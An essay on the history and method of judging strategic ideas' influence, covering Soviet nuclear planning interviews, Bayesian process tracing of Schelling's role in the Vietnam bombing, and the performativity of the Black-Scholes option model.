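The interviews give good evidence that the political leaders were afraid. Iurii Mozzhorin, who ran the leading Soviet missile research institute, told Hines that in June 1968 he had presented a Defence Ministry council with calculations showing that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first.

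In 1972 the General Staff showed the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, the results of a simulated American attack. In the simulation, 80 million Soviet citizens died and 85 percent of industry was destroyed. The exercise included launches of missiles with dummy warheads, and Brezhnev had to press a button. Danilevich, who was standing nearby, remembered him turning pale and asking the defence minister several times whether this was definitely an exercise. According to Danilevich, the political leaders never took part in another nuclear exercise of this kind.

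Danilevich also said the General Staff suppressed the 1972 results because they were bad for morale. Later models assumed that some warheads would miss or fail to explode, which made the damage look more bearable. A historian who found only the later models would therefore think Soviet planners were more optimistic than the people who had seen the 1972 results.

Danilevich was less consistent about what the planners believed. In a taped interview in September 1992, he told Hines and colleagues that the planners had counted up Soviet advantages and "thought that we could win a nuclear war", and that until the early 1980s they accepted that survival was possible. In another taped interview three months later, he said they had concluded by the 1970s that there was "no chance in hell that we would survive". He may have been thinking of different officers, since he described one commander of the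 rocket forces as eager to push the button until he retired in 1985.

Burr and Savranskaya write that nobody in the Soviet leadership believed the country could survive, but these interviews are not enough to establish that. Pipes was probably wrong about Brezhnev, though some Soviet officers seem to have held the view he described.

### Vulnerability and pre-emption

In Western theory, fear is not enough, and on Schelling and Halperin's reasoning each side should also want the other to be able to retaliate. Soviet planners did not want this. Hines found that they regarded the nuclear balance as unstable and thought they would be safe only if they were ahead. Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had never considered vulnerability desirable.

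Garthoff could cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as evidence that Moscow accepted the theory, since a country that limits its missile defences leaves itself open to retaliation. But Danilevich said in 1992 that there had never been any means of intercepting ballistic missiles. If Soviet officials already believed this in 1972, they gave up little by signing.

They also doubted that their own retaliation was assured. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed the rocket forces' committee on science and technology, calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2 percent of its missiles after a full American attack. The rocket forces' own institute put the figure at 10 percent. Danilevich recalled a view that a tenth of the arsenal would be enough to cause unacceptable damage. Soviet forces would barely have met that standard by the institute's estimate and would have fallen far short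 by Kalashnikov's.

In the 1960s these doubts encouraged plans for pre-emption, or striking an enemy who seems about to attack. Crews needed five or six hours to fuel the early missiles and another two or three to attach the warheads, so an American strike would have landed before they finished. The German surprise attack of June 1941 also made officers less willing to wait.

At a meeting of the Soviet Defence Council in July 1969, Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, argued for forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate. By the mid-1970s crews could launch some missiles in about a minute, and planners came to prefer firing after they detected an American launch but before the warheads arrived.

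The witnesses disagree about when the Soviet Union gave up pre-emption. Danilevich said in one interview that it was rejected around 1980, but the summary of another interview puts the rejection after 1985. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, said that the General Staff never really accepted waiting to be hit. Batenin told Hines and colleagues that the Soviet Union would have wanted to strike first if it had detected NATO preparing a nuclear launch in Europe.

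This history fits the Western argument that vulnerable missiles tempt their owners to strike first. But a Soviet officer who knew how long his missiles took to fuel could have reached the same conclusion without reading Schelling. The missiles were a common cause of both sides' thinking, since Western theorists and Soviet planners faced the same problem.

Soviet planners also reasoned in this way about American missiles. Between 1964 and 1966 they set off conventional explosives near test silos, to simulate nuclear explosions at ground level. The tests suggested that an explosion as far as a kilometre away could stop a missile from being usable. Satellite photographs then showed American silos that stood close together and had little protection overhead. The General Staff concluded that the United States did not expect these missiles to survive an attack, and so must intend to fire them first.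 A Western theorist could have drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence, but the Soviet planners drew it from their own tests. (They were partly right about American plans, which did include an option to pre-empt.)

### Limited nuclear options

The witnesses contradict each other most sharply about limited nuclear strikes:

| Witness | Post | Account of Soviet policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
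| Danilevich | General Staff | Planners designed limited options from about 1978 |
| Korobushin | Strategic Rocket Forces | Nobody planned or practised limited strikes, or considered them even in theory |
| Vladimir Dvorkin | The rocket forces' research institute | The institute never studied them |
| Kataev | Party Central Committee staff | Leaders rejected them at meetings he attended |
| Batenin | Aide to Akhromeev | Marshal Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, opposed the idea, while Akhromeev was more open to it |

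Danilevich described one plan to fire six missiles at targets in Europe and two at the United States, so that Americans could not expect to stay out of a limited war. When Hines told him that others denied such planning, he replied that the General Staff had kept it from the rocket forces and the party. This is plausible, because Korobushin and Dvorkin could not have remembered plans they had never seen. But secrecy does not fully explain the disagreement, because Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that he had suggested exercises with limited strikes and that Akhromeev had turned him down.

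In public, the Soviet Union threatened to answer even one American nuclear weapon with everything it had. Danilevich said the threat was meant to frighten the Americans, and that in a real war the leaders would have met to decide what to do. Kataev at first repeated the official position. When Hines asked him what Brezhnev's inner circle would really have done after three American strikes on remote military targets, he hesitated for a long time and said, "I just don't know."

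According to Batenin, Ogarkov thought NATO would be more likely to start a limited nuclear war if it believed the Soviet Union might fight one. He also expected any such war to spread. This was sophisticated reasoning about deterrence, but it led him to reject a conclusion many American strategists had reached.

### What Soviet strategists took from the West

The most direct evidence of borrowing concerns McNamara. In 1990 Danilevich told Hines that McNamara's concepts had been important for Soviet analysis in the 1960s because they were concrete. Hines had the clear impression that Soviet strategists had borrowed from them, but "borrowed" is his word, and the record of the conversation is based on notes.

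In a later, taped interview, Danilevich called McNamara's calculation of how many nuclear weapons were enough "very reasonable" and added that both countries had built far more. Even if Soviet planners admired the calculation at the time, it did not limit how many weapons they built.

Korobushin said that his service had designed its forces for launching under attack and "not on the idea of deterrence". Yet he also said it had calculated that causing unacceptable damage would require destroying 40 to 45 percent of the American economy. This is very close to McNamara's standard of destroying half of Soviet industry, and Korobushin knew roughly what the Americans had calculated for his country. The resemblance may be a sign of borrowing, but any planner who has to decide how many missiles are enough needs a figure like this.

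The best evidence of Western influence concerns limited nuclear war. For most of the 1970s, according to Danilevich, the General Staff dismissed Western theories of controlled escalation as either deception or the work of academics out of touch with reality. Later, he said, "we began to accept the American point of view". He described a pattern in which the Americans adopted a new concept and Soviet officers denounced it, then began to look for an answer to it.

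Even this may not mean that Soviet planners found the theory convincing. If NATO was preparing for limited strikes, the General Staff needed a reply whether or not it thought anyone could control such a war. Hines found that most planners remained sceptical. The American model would still have influenced Soviet planning, but by changing what the Americans were likely to do.

### The arms industry and Marshall's doubts

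Team B and other analysts had inferred Soviet aims partly from Soviet weapons. The BDM study challenged this inference by finding that the defence industry had more power than the armed forces over how many weapons the country built. In 1969, when the Defence Council had to choose between two new intercontinental missiles, it decided to build both. When Dmitrii Ustinov, who had spent decades running the arms industry, became defence minister in 1976, one general felt that the enemy had taken over the armed forces. If factories built missiles mainly to stay busy, the size of the arsenal is weak evidence of whether anyone expected to win a war with it.

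Marshall, who had sponsored the study, was not entirely satisfied with its findings and apparently doubted that industry had played such a large part in setting the size of the forces. Burr and Savranskaya describe a September 1995 memorandum in which he noted that Hines had left BDM before finishing the report.

The interviews give grounds for his doubts. Officers had an obvious motive to blame industry for an arms race that had helped to ruin the country, and Danilevich said at one point that the General Staff had the decisive voice in weapons policy. But Hines reports that people from industry also remembered the armed forces often losing these arguments. The finding is probably right about waste and duplication, but it is less secure as an explanation of the whole build-up, because Danilevich and others also said that the Soviet Union wanted to get ahead of the United States.

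### What the documents add

Hines tried repeatedly to see Central Committee and Defence Ministry papers from after 1960 but failed. He did have lectures from the General Staff's academy, which an Afghan colonel had copied down between 1973 and 1975. The lectures support the witnesses who said that planners were moving from strategic pre-emption to launching under attack, although the lecturers still allowed for pre-emption in Europe.

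East German military files, which became available after German reunification, led to another argument. The German Defence Ministry took Warsaw Pact exercises as evidence that the Pact planned to use nuclear weapons first. The historian Beatrice Heuser studied the same material and found that the exercises always assumed NATO was preparing a nuclear strike. Hines agreed with her and accused the ministry of confusing a first strike with pre-emption. But when he asked Danilevich how first use differed from a pre-emptive strike, Danilevich said there was no difference. The distinction also depends on reading the other side's preparations correctly, which would have been hard in a crisis.

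Kataev, the party official who joined in Korobushin's interview, left working notes and technical papers that are now at the Hoover Institution. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, used them in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) to show that American intelligence had substantially overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of their silos. The Soviet force of the 1970s could not have carried out a successful first strike, and Podvig argues that Soviet planners never tried to build one that could.

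On technical matters, the papers deserve more trust than the interviews. Hines's witnesses put the strength of Soviet silos and other missile facilities at anywhere from 50 to 400 kilograms per square centimetre, and Kataev himself dated the American MX missile to the mid-1960s, years before the programme began. The papers also weaken the testimony of one of Ustinov's aides, who told Hines that Marshal Grechko, the defence minister until 1976, seemed to favour a first strike. Grechko may have favoured one, but the Soviet Union did not build the missiles for it. Podvig's findings are easier to reconcile with the witnesses who said that Moscow wanted superiority, because a government can want more missiles than its rival without expecting to disarm it.

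In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that Soviet leaders in the later Cold War did not take mutual assured destruction for granted, and feared that improvements in American counterforce could undermine their ability to retaliate. This agrees with Kalashnikov's estimates and is compatible with Podvig's conclusion, because planners can rely on retaliation and still worry that it will fail. But Green and Long drew partly on the BDM interviews, so their work is not fully independent confirmation of what the witnesses said.

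Historians cannot establish from the papers or the interviews where Soviet ideas came from. They would need staff papers that show when Soviet planners read particular Western works and what they changed afterwards.

### Deterred without the theory

A leader can be deterred without accepting the theory of deterrence, because he only has to believe that the risks of attacking outweigh the gains. Suppose he values a successful surprise attack at 10 and the destruction of his own cities at minus 1,000. He should hold back if he thinks there is even a 1 percent chance of retaliation. He does not have to believe that the balance is stable, or that his enemy should be able to destroy his cities.

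The same leader may keep building missiles, shelters and defences because he does not want to be vulnerable and is not sure that his own forces would survive an attack. To an outsider, this would look much like preparing to win a nuclear war. Danilevich described the General Staff's approach as a policy of deterrence combined with a strategy of overwhelming destruction. Its officers wanted to prevent a war, and to destroy the United States if one broke out anyway.

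James Schlesinger thought his policy of limited nuclear options could deter Soviet leaders whether or not they accepted the theory behind it. He hoped they would respond to a limited strike with restraint. But if they did not believe a nuclear war could stay limited, he thought they would be deterred by the expectation that any American strike would lead to all-out war. Western theory could therefore have affected Soviet behaviour through the American forces and plans it encouraged, even if nobody in Moscow believed it.

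## Whether the decision would have been the same without the model

Historians can't rerun the Cold War without its strategists, so to judge whether a decision depended on a model, they have to compare explanations of what did happen. The usual method is process tracing, which Bennett and Checkel define in *Process Tracing* (2015) as using evidence from within a case to judge explanations of that case. The political scientist Alexander George borrowed the term in 1979 from psychologists studying the mental steps people take to reach decisions.

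A researcher starts with at least two explanations for a decision and works out what to expect at each step if each were true. If a model changed a minister's mind, her papers from before and after she saw it should differ. If she only wanted support for a settled plan, the plan should appear in her papers before she saw the model.

### Four tests and the rule behind them

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) explains four tests that political scientists use to sort evidence. The tests differ in how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it. A straw-in-the-wind test, such as whether the minister had a copy of the strategist's book on her shelf, makes little difference either way. An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing proves little. One hoop test is whether the minister had heard of the model before she made the decision.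 Passing a smoking-gun test, such as finding a draft in which she crosses out her plan and writes in the model's, strongly supports the explanation, but failing weakens it only slightly. A doubly decisive test would settle the matter either way, as a complete set of dated drafts might.

The table uses illustrative probabilities from graphs that Bennett and Checkel reprint. The last two columns show how confidence in the explanation changes for someone who starts out 50 percent confident.

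| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence if the evidence turns up | Confidence if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

These results follow from Bayes's rule, which states that the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the evidence under one explanation divided by its chance under the rival. For the smoking gun, the ratio is 40 divided by 5, or 8, so even odds become 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent.

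Bennett's appendix to the book applies the rule to Nina Tannenwald's research on the "nuclear taboo", the theory that moral objections have kept leaders from using nuclear weapons. Suppose someone is 40 percent confident in the theory. Tannenwald found that officials raised moral objections in their discussions, which Bennett puts at 90 percent likely if the theory is true and 70 percent likely if it is false. That raises confidence only to 46 percent. She also found advocates of nuclear use complaining that such objections constrained them. Bennett puts this at only 20 percent likely if the theory is true and 5 percent likely if it is false, but it raises confidence from 40 to 73 percent because the ratio between the two likelihoods is much larger.

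Evidence that fits an explanation can still count against it. In another of Bennett's examples, a detective equally suspects a trained killer, who could have used any of ten weapons, and a jealous lover, who had only a gun and a knife. The victim was shot. Both suspects had guns, but the lover was five times as likely to use one, so the chance that the trained killer did it falls from one in two to one in six. Similarly, a minister's quotation of a strategist in a speech may fit the claim that he persuaded her, but she might be even more likely to quote him if she had already made up her mind and needed an authority. Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman, who have written guidelines for using Bayes's rule in process tracing, advise researchers to imagine, for each explanation, being in a world where it is true and to ask how surprising the evidence would be there.

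These tests are weaker when the evidence is in doubt. Mahoney points out that if a historian isn't sure a draft is genuine or correctly dated, a smoking-gun test or hoop test based on it becomes a straw-in-the-wind test.

### Tracing an idea

Ideas are harder to trace than money or votes. In a chapter of the same book, Alan Jacobs gives three reasons: politicians have an incentive to exaggerate their principles, much of an idea's effect happens in people's heads, and people's beliefs and interests often lead to the same choice. He advises researchers to look well beyond the moment of decision.

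Researchers can check whether people held the idea before it served their interests, and whether they kept it after it stopped serving them. Judith Goldstein traced the free-trade ideas behind American policy after 1945 to university economics departments decades earlier. Congress and successive presidents kept cutting tariffs even as the country's trade position worsened and well-organised interest groups lobbied for protection.

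The idea should also have come from outside the situation. Alastair Iain Johnston found that many Chinese officials had spent time at Western security institutes or trained with American arms control groups, much of it before China became more cooperative on arms control. But officials can pick whichever foreign ideas suit them, so Johnston looked at which agreements China accepted. He found that it mostly joined those that required its armed forces to give up little and avoided those with substantial, binding limits. China's interests explain that pattern better than new ideas do.

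Jacobs gives more weight to what people say in private. In his research on Germany's 1889 public pension scheme, he found that officials privately discussed pensions as a form of insurance, which implied building up a fund. They never discussed the risk that a later government would raid the fund. That risk was real, since political misuse wiped out the fund within thirty years, and some of the officials could have cited it to argue for the outcome they wanted. The transcripts are fairly complete, so the omission is good evidence that the comparison with insurance directed their attention.

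Cases are most useful when people's ideas and interests would lead them to different choices. When Russia went to war in Chechnya, its army stood to gain resources and a larger role. Yet Andrew Bennett found that veterans of the failed war in Afghanistan were among the fiercest military opponents of the Chechen war. Their experience in Afghanistan, rather than the army's institutional interest, explains their opposition.

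### What archives add and how they mislead

Archives hold papers that officials wrote for each other, and the markings on them can help show who read them. A note on a memorandum of June 2, 1964, listed in *Historical Documents*, indicates that John McNaughton, one of McNamara's closest advisers on Vietnam, saw it. That doesn't show that he agreed with it, but the claim that reading it influenced him passes a hoop test, which is a test a claim must pass to be true.

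Option papers show what a government might have done instead. In October 1964 George Ball, a senior State Department official, set out four options for Vietnam: continue as before, take over the war, bomb the North, or work for a political settlement. But the drafter chooses which options to include, and can put a favourite between two that nobody would accept.

Early drafts are often franker than final versions. On March 24, 1965, when the bombing of North Vietnam had already begun, McNaughton wrote in a first draft for McNamara that American policy "appears to be drifting" (*Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam*, Hostos Community College, 1965). The government had rejected all three possible remedies: strikes to break Hanoi's will, large troop deployments and a negotiated exit.

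The record also has gaps. William Bundy, then an assistant secretary of state, recalled that President Johnson had asked for Ball's paper at a meeting on October 3. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, neither Johnson's diary nor the secretary of state's appointment book lists a meeting that day. Either Bundy had the date wrong or nobody wrote the meeting down.

Officials may not be candid in secret either. Jacobs warns that officials in closed meetings choose arguments that will win over their colleagues, and that people who keep or release records may hold back those that reveal selfish motives. An official may also write a memorandum mainly to put on record that he gave a warning. These habits tend to make ideas look more influential than they were, because a minister would rather leave a record of a strategic argument than of a worry about the next election.

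Finding no mention of a strategist in an archive, like finding no citation, is weak evidence against influence unless influence would probably have left a record. If a strategist with influence had a 20 percent chance of being credited in a surviving paper, and one without it had a 5 percent chance, finding no such paper would lower 50 percent confidence in the strategist's influence only to 46 percent. If the strategist with influence instead had a 90 percent chance of being credited, finding no such paper would lower that confidence to 10 percent.

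### Schelling and the bombing of North Vietnam

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling treated war as a violent form of bargaining. A state can hurt its enemy a little, threaten to hurt it more, and offer to stop if the enemy gives way. He later called this "compellence", unlike deterrence, which only has to keep the enemy from acting. Compellence works only if the enemy knows what to do and believes that the pain will get worse if it refuses and end if it complies.

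In March 1965 the United States began Operation Rolling Thunder, a bombing campaign against North Vietnam that Johnson gradually widened. Fred Kaplan thinks Schelling's theory was behind it. In an article excerpted in History News Network's *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*, he writes that Johnson and McNamara "adopted Schelling's concept" while looking for ways to step up military action in early 1964.

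*Some Like it Cold* (Sent, 2006) retells the story from Kaplan's earlier book. Schelling had turned down a Pentagon job and recommended McNaughton, a friend from their work on the Marshall Plan in Paris, promising to advise him on strategy. When the administration was planning to bomb, McNaughton asked Schelling what kind of campaign would make the North Vietnamese understand the signals and respond as Washington wanted. Schelling could not come up with a plausible answer, but he did say that the bombing should not last more than a few weeks.

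Daniel Ellsberg, a former student of Schelling's, was working in the Pentagon at the time. In a confidential paper, *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (Ellsberg, 1970), he called it "highly unlikely" that officials had deliberately applied the theory. He thought Schelling and others had put into general terms what many officials already believed.

The dispute is about whether Schelling's theory explains why the American bombing campaign was gradual. The theory isn't needed to explain why the United States bombed at all, because the Joint Chiefs wanted a heavier attack from the start. McNaughton called the heavier attack a "full/fast squeeze" and the gradual alternative "progressive squeeze-and-talk". Either the campaign would have taken a noticeably different form without the theory, or it would have been much the same and the theory at most supplied words for it.

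The gradual bombing hardly helps to choose between them, because Johnson had several other reasons for restraint. Clodfelter (2015) emphasises Johnson's fear that China would intervene, as it had in Korea, and his worry that the United States would look like Goliath. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices*, one of Johnson's advisers connects the president's decisions on Vietnam with his domestic programme, the Great Society. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, limited measures also appealed to the administration because they carried little political risk and kept the president's options open.

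Five other pieces of evidence are more useful. The probabilities below are illustrative judgments, not measurements.

| Evidence | Chance if the theory shaped the campaign | Chance if it only supplied words | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McNaughton consulted Schelling before the bombing | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Schelling could not say how the bombing should work | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Officials had proposed coercing North Vietnam in 1961 | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |
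| Private papers linked the bombing to North Vietnam's behaviour | 90% | 45% | 2 |
| American demands stayed vague, and the bombing lasted more than three years | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |

The consultation gets a ratio of only 2 because the two men were friends and McNaughton might well have asked for advice anyway. Schelling's failure to answer counts against his influence, but not decisively, since McNaughton could have absorbed the theory from earlier conversations or from Schelling's books.

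Ellsberg traces the coercive policy to Maxwell Taylor and Walt Rostow, who proposed it in 1961 for use if needed and were both still influential in 1964 and 1965. This is some evidence that the decision would have been the same without Schelling's model, but it is weaker because his book came out the year before their proposal.

The best evidence that Schelling influenced officials is what they wrote in private. In *Excerpts from McGeorge Bundy's Memo to President Johnson, February 7, 1965*, Bundy (1965), who was Johnson's national security adviser and William Bundy's brother, recommends making clear that reprisals "will be reduced or stopped" when attacks in the South are. Fear of China would explain small raids but not that offer, which the Cuban missile crisis might explain. In 1962 McNamara had argued for a blockade as limited pressure that the United States could increase, and Ellsberg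 saw an unmistakable resemblance between that argument and those of late 1964.

Shared vocabulary is weak evidence that the model changed the decision. In June 1964 the Joint Chiefs described one possible air campaign as a way to "compel" Hanoi to stop supporting the insurgency (Taylor, 1964, *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Taylor)*). They were proposing to destroy as much of North Vietnam's will and capabilities as that required, so generals who were not advocating gradual pressure used a word much like the model's.

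The way the government ran the campaign fits the theory badly. Internal papers listed specific hopes, such as the removal of North Vietnamese personnel and an end to infiltration, but Ellsberg says that officials never gave Hanoi precise demands. They disagreed about what to ask for, and the gradual option attracted support partly because it left the question open. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 3* says that the administration adopted the graduated approach even though officials were hesitant about whether it would work. Johnson ended Rolling Thunder on October 31, 1968, more than three and a half years after it began.

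Ellsberg's own verdict is not in the table because he based it partly on the same facts, and including it would count them twice. Nor is a recollection by the British politician Denis Healey, quoted on Powerbase's *Thomas Schelling*, that Schelling expressed guilt after visiting Vietnam. Schelling could have felt guilty whether the government had followed his theory or only borrowed its language. (Sent says he never apologised.)

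Multiplying the five ratios gives 0.32. Someone who started at even odds would therefore end up 24 percent confident that the theory shaped the campaign. Other assumptions give different answers:

| Assumption | Confidence that the theory shaped the campaign |
| --- | --- |
| As in the table, starting at 50% | 24% |
| Starting at 75% | 49% |
| Starting at 25% | 10% |
| Starting at 50%, but dropping the last ratio | 44% |
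| Starting at 50%, but the private papers are equally likely either way | 14% |
| Starting at 75% and dropping the last ratio | 71% |
| Starting at 25%, with the private papers equally likely either way | 5% |

Someone might drop the last ratio because Schelling's difficulty and the vague demands may both have arisen from nobody knowing what bombing could make Hanoi do. If so, multiplying by both ratios would exaggerate the case against him. If the missile crisis had taught officials the same lesson, the private papers would be equally likely with or without his influence.

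On balance the evidence is against Kaplan's claim, but not strongly. McNaughton's drafts from just before and after he consulted Schelling would help most to settle the question. If they showed him adding a feature of the plan on Schelling's advice, and this evidence had a likelihood ratio of 8, like the smoking gun above, the probability of Kaplan's claim would rise from 24 percent to 72 percent. If a thorough search found no such evidence, the probability would fall to 17 percent.

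The answer also depends on which ideas we imagine removing. Schelling was one of several people who developed the theory of limited war. Rosen writes in *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War* that a small group of scholars and analysts did their most important work on it in the mid-1950s. If the claim is that this whole body of theory shaped the campaign, the proposals of 1961 and Schelling's failure to answer McNaughton no longer count against it. Setting the likelihood ratios for those two pieces of evidence to 1 and starting from even odds gives this broader claim a probability of 62 percent.

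That figure may be too high, because the Korean War could have caused both the theory and the restraint. Yuen Foong Khong, whose work Jacobs describes, found that American officials repeatedly reasoned about Vietnam in private by comparing it with Korea and with the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. In that case ideas did influence the war, but they came from officials' understanding of history rather than strategic theory.

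### The objection that the numbers are invented

One objection is that nobody knows whether the chance of vague demands was 20 percent or 35 percent. Bennett reports that some specialists in process tracing consider using such figures explicitly impractical and think it gives a false sense of precision.

He replies that historians already make these judgments without stating them. When Ellsberg called conscious use of the theory "highly unlikely", he was giving a probability without a number. Writing the figures down lets a critic challenge one of them and see how much the conclusion changes. Researchers can use ranges instead of single figures.

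Strong evidence can bring people with different starting beliefs close to agreement. Suppose one person thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a coin has two heads and another thinks there is a 50 percent chance. After ten heads in a row, they should be 91 and 99.9 percent confident that it does. But they agree about how likely heads would be with each kind of coin, whereas historians may disagree about how likely the evidence would be if a model had changed a government's decision and if it had not.

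The reply therefore works less well for Schelling than for the coin. None of the five pieces of evidence shifts the odds by more than a factor of two and a half, so historians who start with very different views will still disagree after weighing them. The 24 percent figure deserves little trust as a measurement, but it helps to locate the source of the disagreement. Someone who accepts the table and still thinks that Schelling's theory probably shaped the campaign must have been at least 76 percent confident of it to begin with.

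## Whether behaviour comes to match the model

Researchers can also look for influence by studying many decisions and checking whether behaviour moved closer to a model's predictions after people began using the model. In the best-known convergence test of this kind, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie examined whether a mathematical model of option prices had changed the market it described.

### Four kinds of performativity

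Performativity is the effect of a theory's use on the thing the theory describes. The term comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that someone who says "I apologize" is making an apology rather than describing one. In a chapter of *Do Economists Make Markets?* (MacKenzie, Muniesa and Siu, 2007), MacKenzie distinguishes four kinds:

- **Generic performativity:** people use the theory in practice.
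- **Effective performativity:** using it makes a difference to what happens.
- **Barnesian performativity:** using it makes the world more like the theory.
- **Counterperformativity:** using it makes the world less like the theory.

The third is named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who thought much social knowledge works like money. A banknote is money because people believe it is and act accordingly, and their actions make the belief true.

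Effective performativity is close to what influence means for a strategic model. The last two kinds are special cases of it, so a model can fail a convergence test and still have influenced people. It may have changed their behaviour without becoming more or less accurate.

Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, worries that the bar for calling a theory "performed" may be too low. Markets consist of what people do, so in a trivial sense people perform any theory they use there. Mäki, in *Saving Austin from MacKenzie*, objects that MacKenzie stretches Austin's term too far. Neither objection counts against the Barnesian claim, which is causal and could turn out to be false.

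### What the option model predicts

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed "strike" price on or before a certain date, and a put option gives the right to sell. Traders had bought and sold options for centuries using rules of thumb. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a way to calculate what an option should cost.

They showed that, under idealised conditions, a trader could combine an option with a constantly adjusted holding of shares and cash so that gains on one side exactly cancelled losses on the other. A combination with no risk should earn the same interest as a safe loan. If it earned more, traders could make free profits, and their trading would move the option's price until the profits disappeared. With interest at zero, this reasoning gives the following value for a call:

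*C* = *S* × N(*d*₁) − *K* × N(*d*₂)

Here *S* is the share price, *K* is the strike price, and N gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If σ is the share's volatility (how much its price fluctuates over a year) and *T* is the time left in years, then *d*₁ = ln(*S*/*K*)/(σ√*T*) + σ√*T*/2, and *d*₂ = *d*₁ − σ√*T*.

Traders can look up everything in the formula except future volatility. They can run the formula backwards from an option's market price to find the volatility that would justify that price, which is called the option's implied volatility. Options on the same share with the same expiry date all depend on how much that share will move over the same period, so the model predicts that they will have the same implied volatility whatever their strike price. A graph of implied volatility against strike price should therefore be a flat line.

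Suppose a share costs $100 and has a volatility of 30 percent. The formula values a three-month call at $5.98 if the strike price is $100 and at $2.50 if it is $110. If the first call sells for $5.98 but the second sells for $3.56, the second has an implied volatility of 36 percent, and the line plotting implied volatility against strike price is not flat.

### Option prices before and after 1973

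The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on April 26, 1973, just before Black and Scholes's paper appeared in print. MacKenzie describes a poor fit between the market and the model at first, then a close fit, and then a lasting departure.

| Period | Market | Difference from the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1966–69 | Informal New York market | Sellers generally received more than the model's price |
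| April 1973 | Chicago, opening day | Calls perhaps 30–40% too expensive |
| August 1976 – August 1978 | Chicago, options on shares | Typically about 2% |
| 1980s, before the crash | Options on share indexes | About 1% |
| After October 1987 | Options on share indexes | Implied volatility varies with strike price |

The opening-day figure comes from Mathew Gladstein, who worked at a securities firm that had hired Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices. He gave it to MacKenzie in an interview 26 years later, so he may have misremembered it. There is some support for the figure, though. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) reports that Scholes's student Dan Galai found early Chicago prices fitted the model even less well than New York prices did.

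The two later percentages come from the economist Mark Rubinstein, who measured something different. He took pairs of options on the same share, found the volatility that best fitted both prices, and measured how far the prices still were from the model, without estimating volatility independently. This tests whether the line is flat, so a market where every option's implied volatility was too high by the same amount would pass. The fall from 30–40 percent to 2 percent therefore overstates the convergence.

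### How traders could have flattened the line

MacKenzie thinks the model helped to flatten the line because traders used it to look for prices that differed from the model's. Black sold sheets of theoretical prices, which traders carried around the exchange floor. In 1975, sheets for 100 shares cost $300 a month. In the example above, a trader with the sheets would sell the overpriced $110 calls and buy $100 calls, selling almost two for each one bought to roughly cancel the effect of small movements in the share price. As more traders did this, the price of the $110 calls would fall towards the model's value.

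If traders who followed the model were willing to sell options for less, those who didn't believe in it had to match their prices or lose business. Firms that guaranteed traders' debts also used the model to monitor risk, so even a sceptical trader might have to consult it.

Some of the model's unrealistic assumptions also became more accurate. It ignores trading costs, and these fell after the New York Stock Exchange abolished fixed commissions in May 1975. MacKenzie attributes most, but not all, such changes to technology and free-market politics. A lawyer for the Chicago exchange told him that the model had helped persuade regulators that options were not just gambling. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) concludes that option theory succeeded because markets changed and traders used it, not because it had discovered patterns that already existed.

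The case for effective performativity is stronger than that for Barnesian performativity. Nobody can calculate implied volatility without an option model, and trading firms soon used implied volatility to coordinate their staff. If a trader in one city reported that options on one oil company implied a volatility of 15 percent, and a colleague elsewhere reported 13 percent for another company, headquarters could decide which was the better buy. MacKenzie says the evidence that such trading flattened the line is circumstantial.

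### The 1987 crash

The close fit ended on October 19, 1987, when American share prices collapsed. The model assumes that extreme price movements are very rare, and on that assumption the fall in share-index futures had a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰. Implied volatility has varied with strike price ever since, a pattern traders call the skew. Options that protect against a large fall now cost more than the model implies.

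The skew shows that other patterns were possible, which makes it more plausible that the model's use helped to produce the flat line. MacKenzie uses the skew to answer the objection that the model was simply correct and traders gradually learned the right prices. If that were so, the line should have stayed flat.

The model's use may have contributed to the crash. Some investment funds had bought "portfolio insurance", which used option theory and was meant to keep the value of their shares above a set minimum. This required the funds to sell as prices fell, and an official inquiry later named these sales as a major factor in the collapse. If the sales did make the crash worse, this was counterperformativity, because using the model made the market less like the model. But MacKenzie accepts that no one can prove that the sales played a part or that they didn't.

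### Prices that fitted before the model existed

Several historians have studied option prices from long before 1973. Moore and Juh examined the Johannesburg Stock Exchange between 1908 and 1922 and found, according to MacKenzie, that investors already had "an intuitive grasp" of what determines an option's value. If prices were already fairly close to the model, the model had less scope to change them. Chambers and Saleuddin's work on commodity options between the world wars raises the same difficulty.

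Moore and Juh also found that modern options sold to small investors in Johannesburg were about as badly priced as those of the early twentieth century. This counts against any claim that publishing the model was enough to change prices. MacKenzie accepts this and argues that the model had its effect in Chicago because traders there could see each other's prices and competed hard.

*Option markets and implied volatility* (Mixon, 2009) provides the most detailed comparison, between brokers' quotations for about a dozen American shares from 1873 to 1875 and prices from 2001 to 2004. Unlike modern buyers, those in the 1870s paid a fixed dollar a share plus commission and bargained over the strike price rather than the premium. Yet all seven regularities Mixon checked, including a skew, appeared in both periods.

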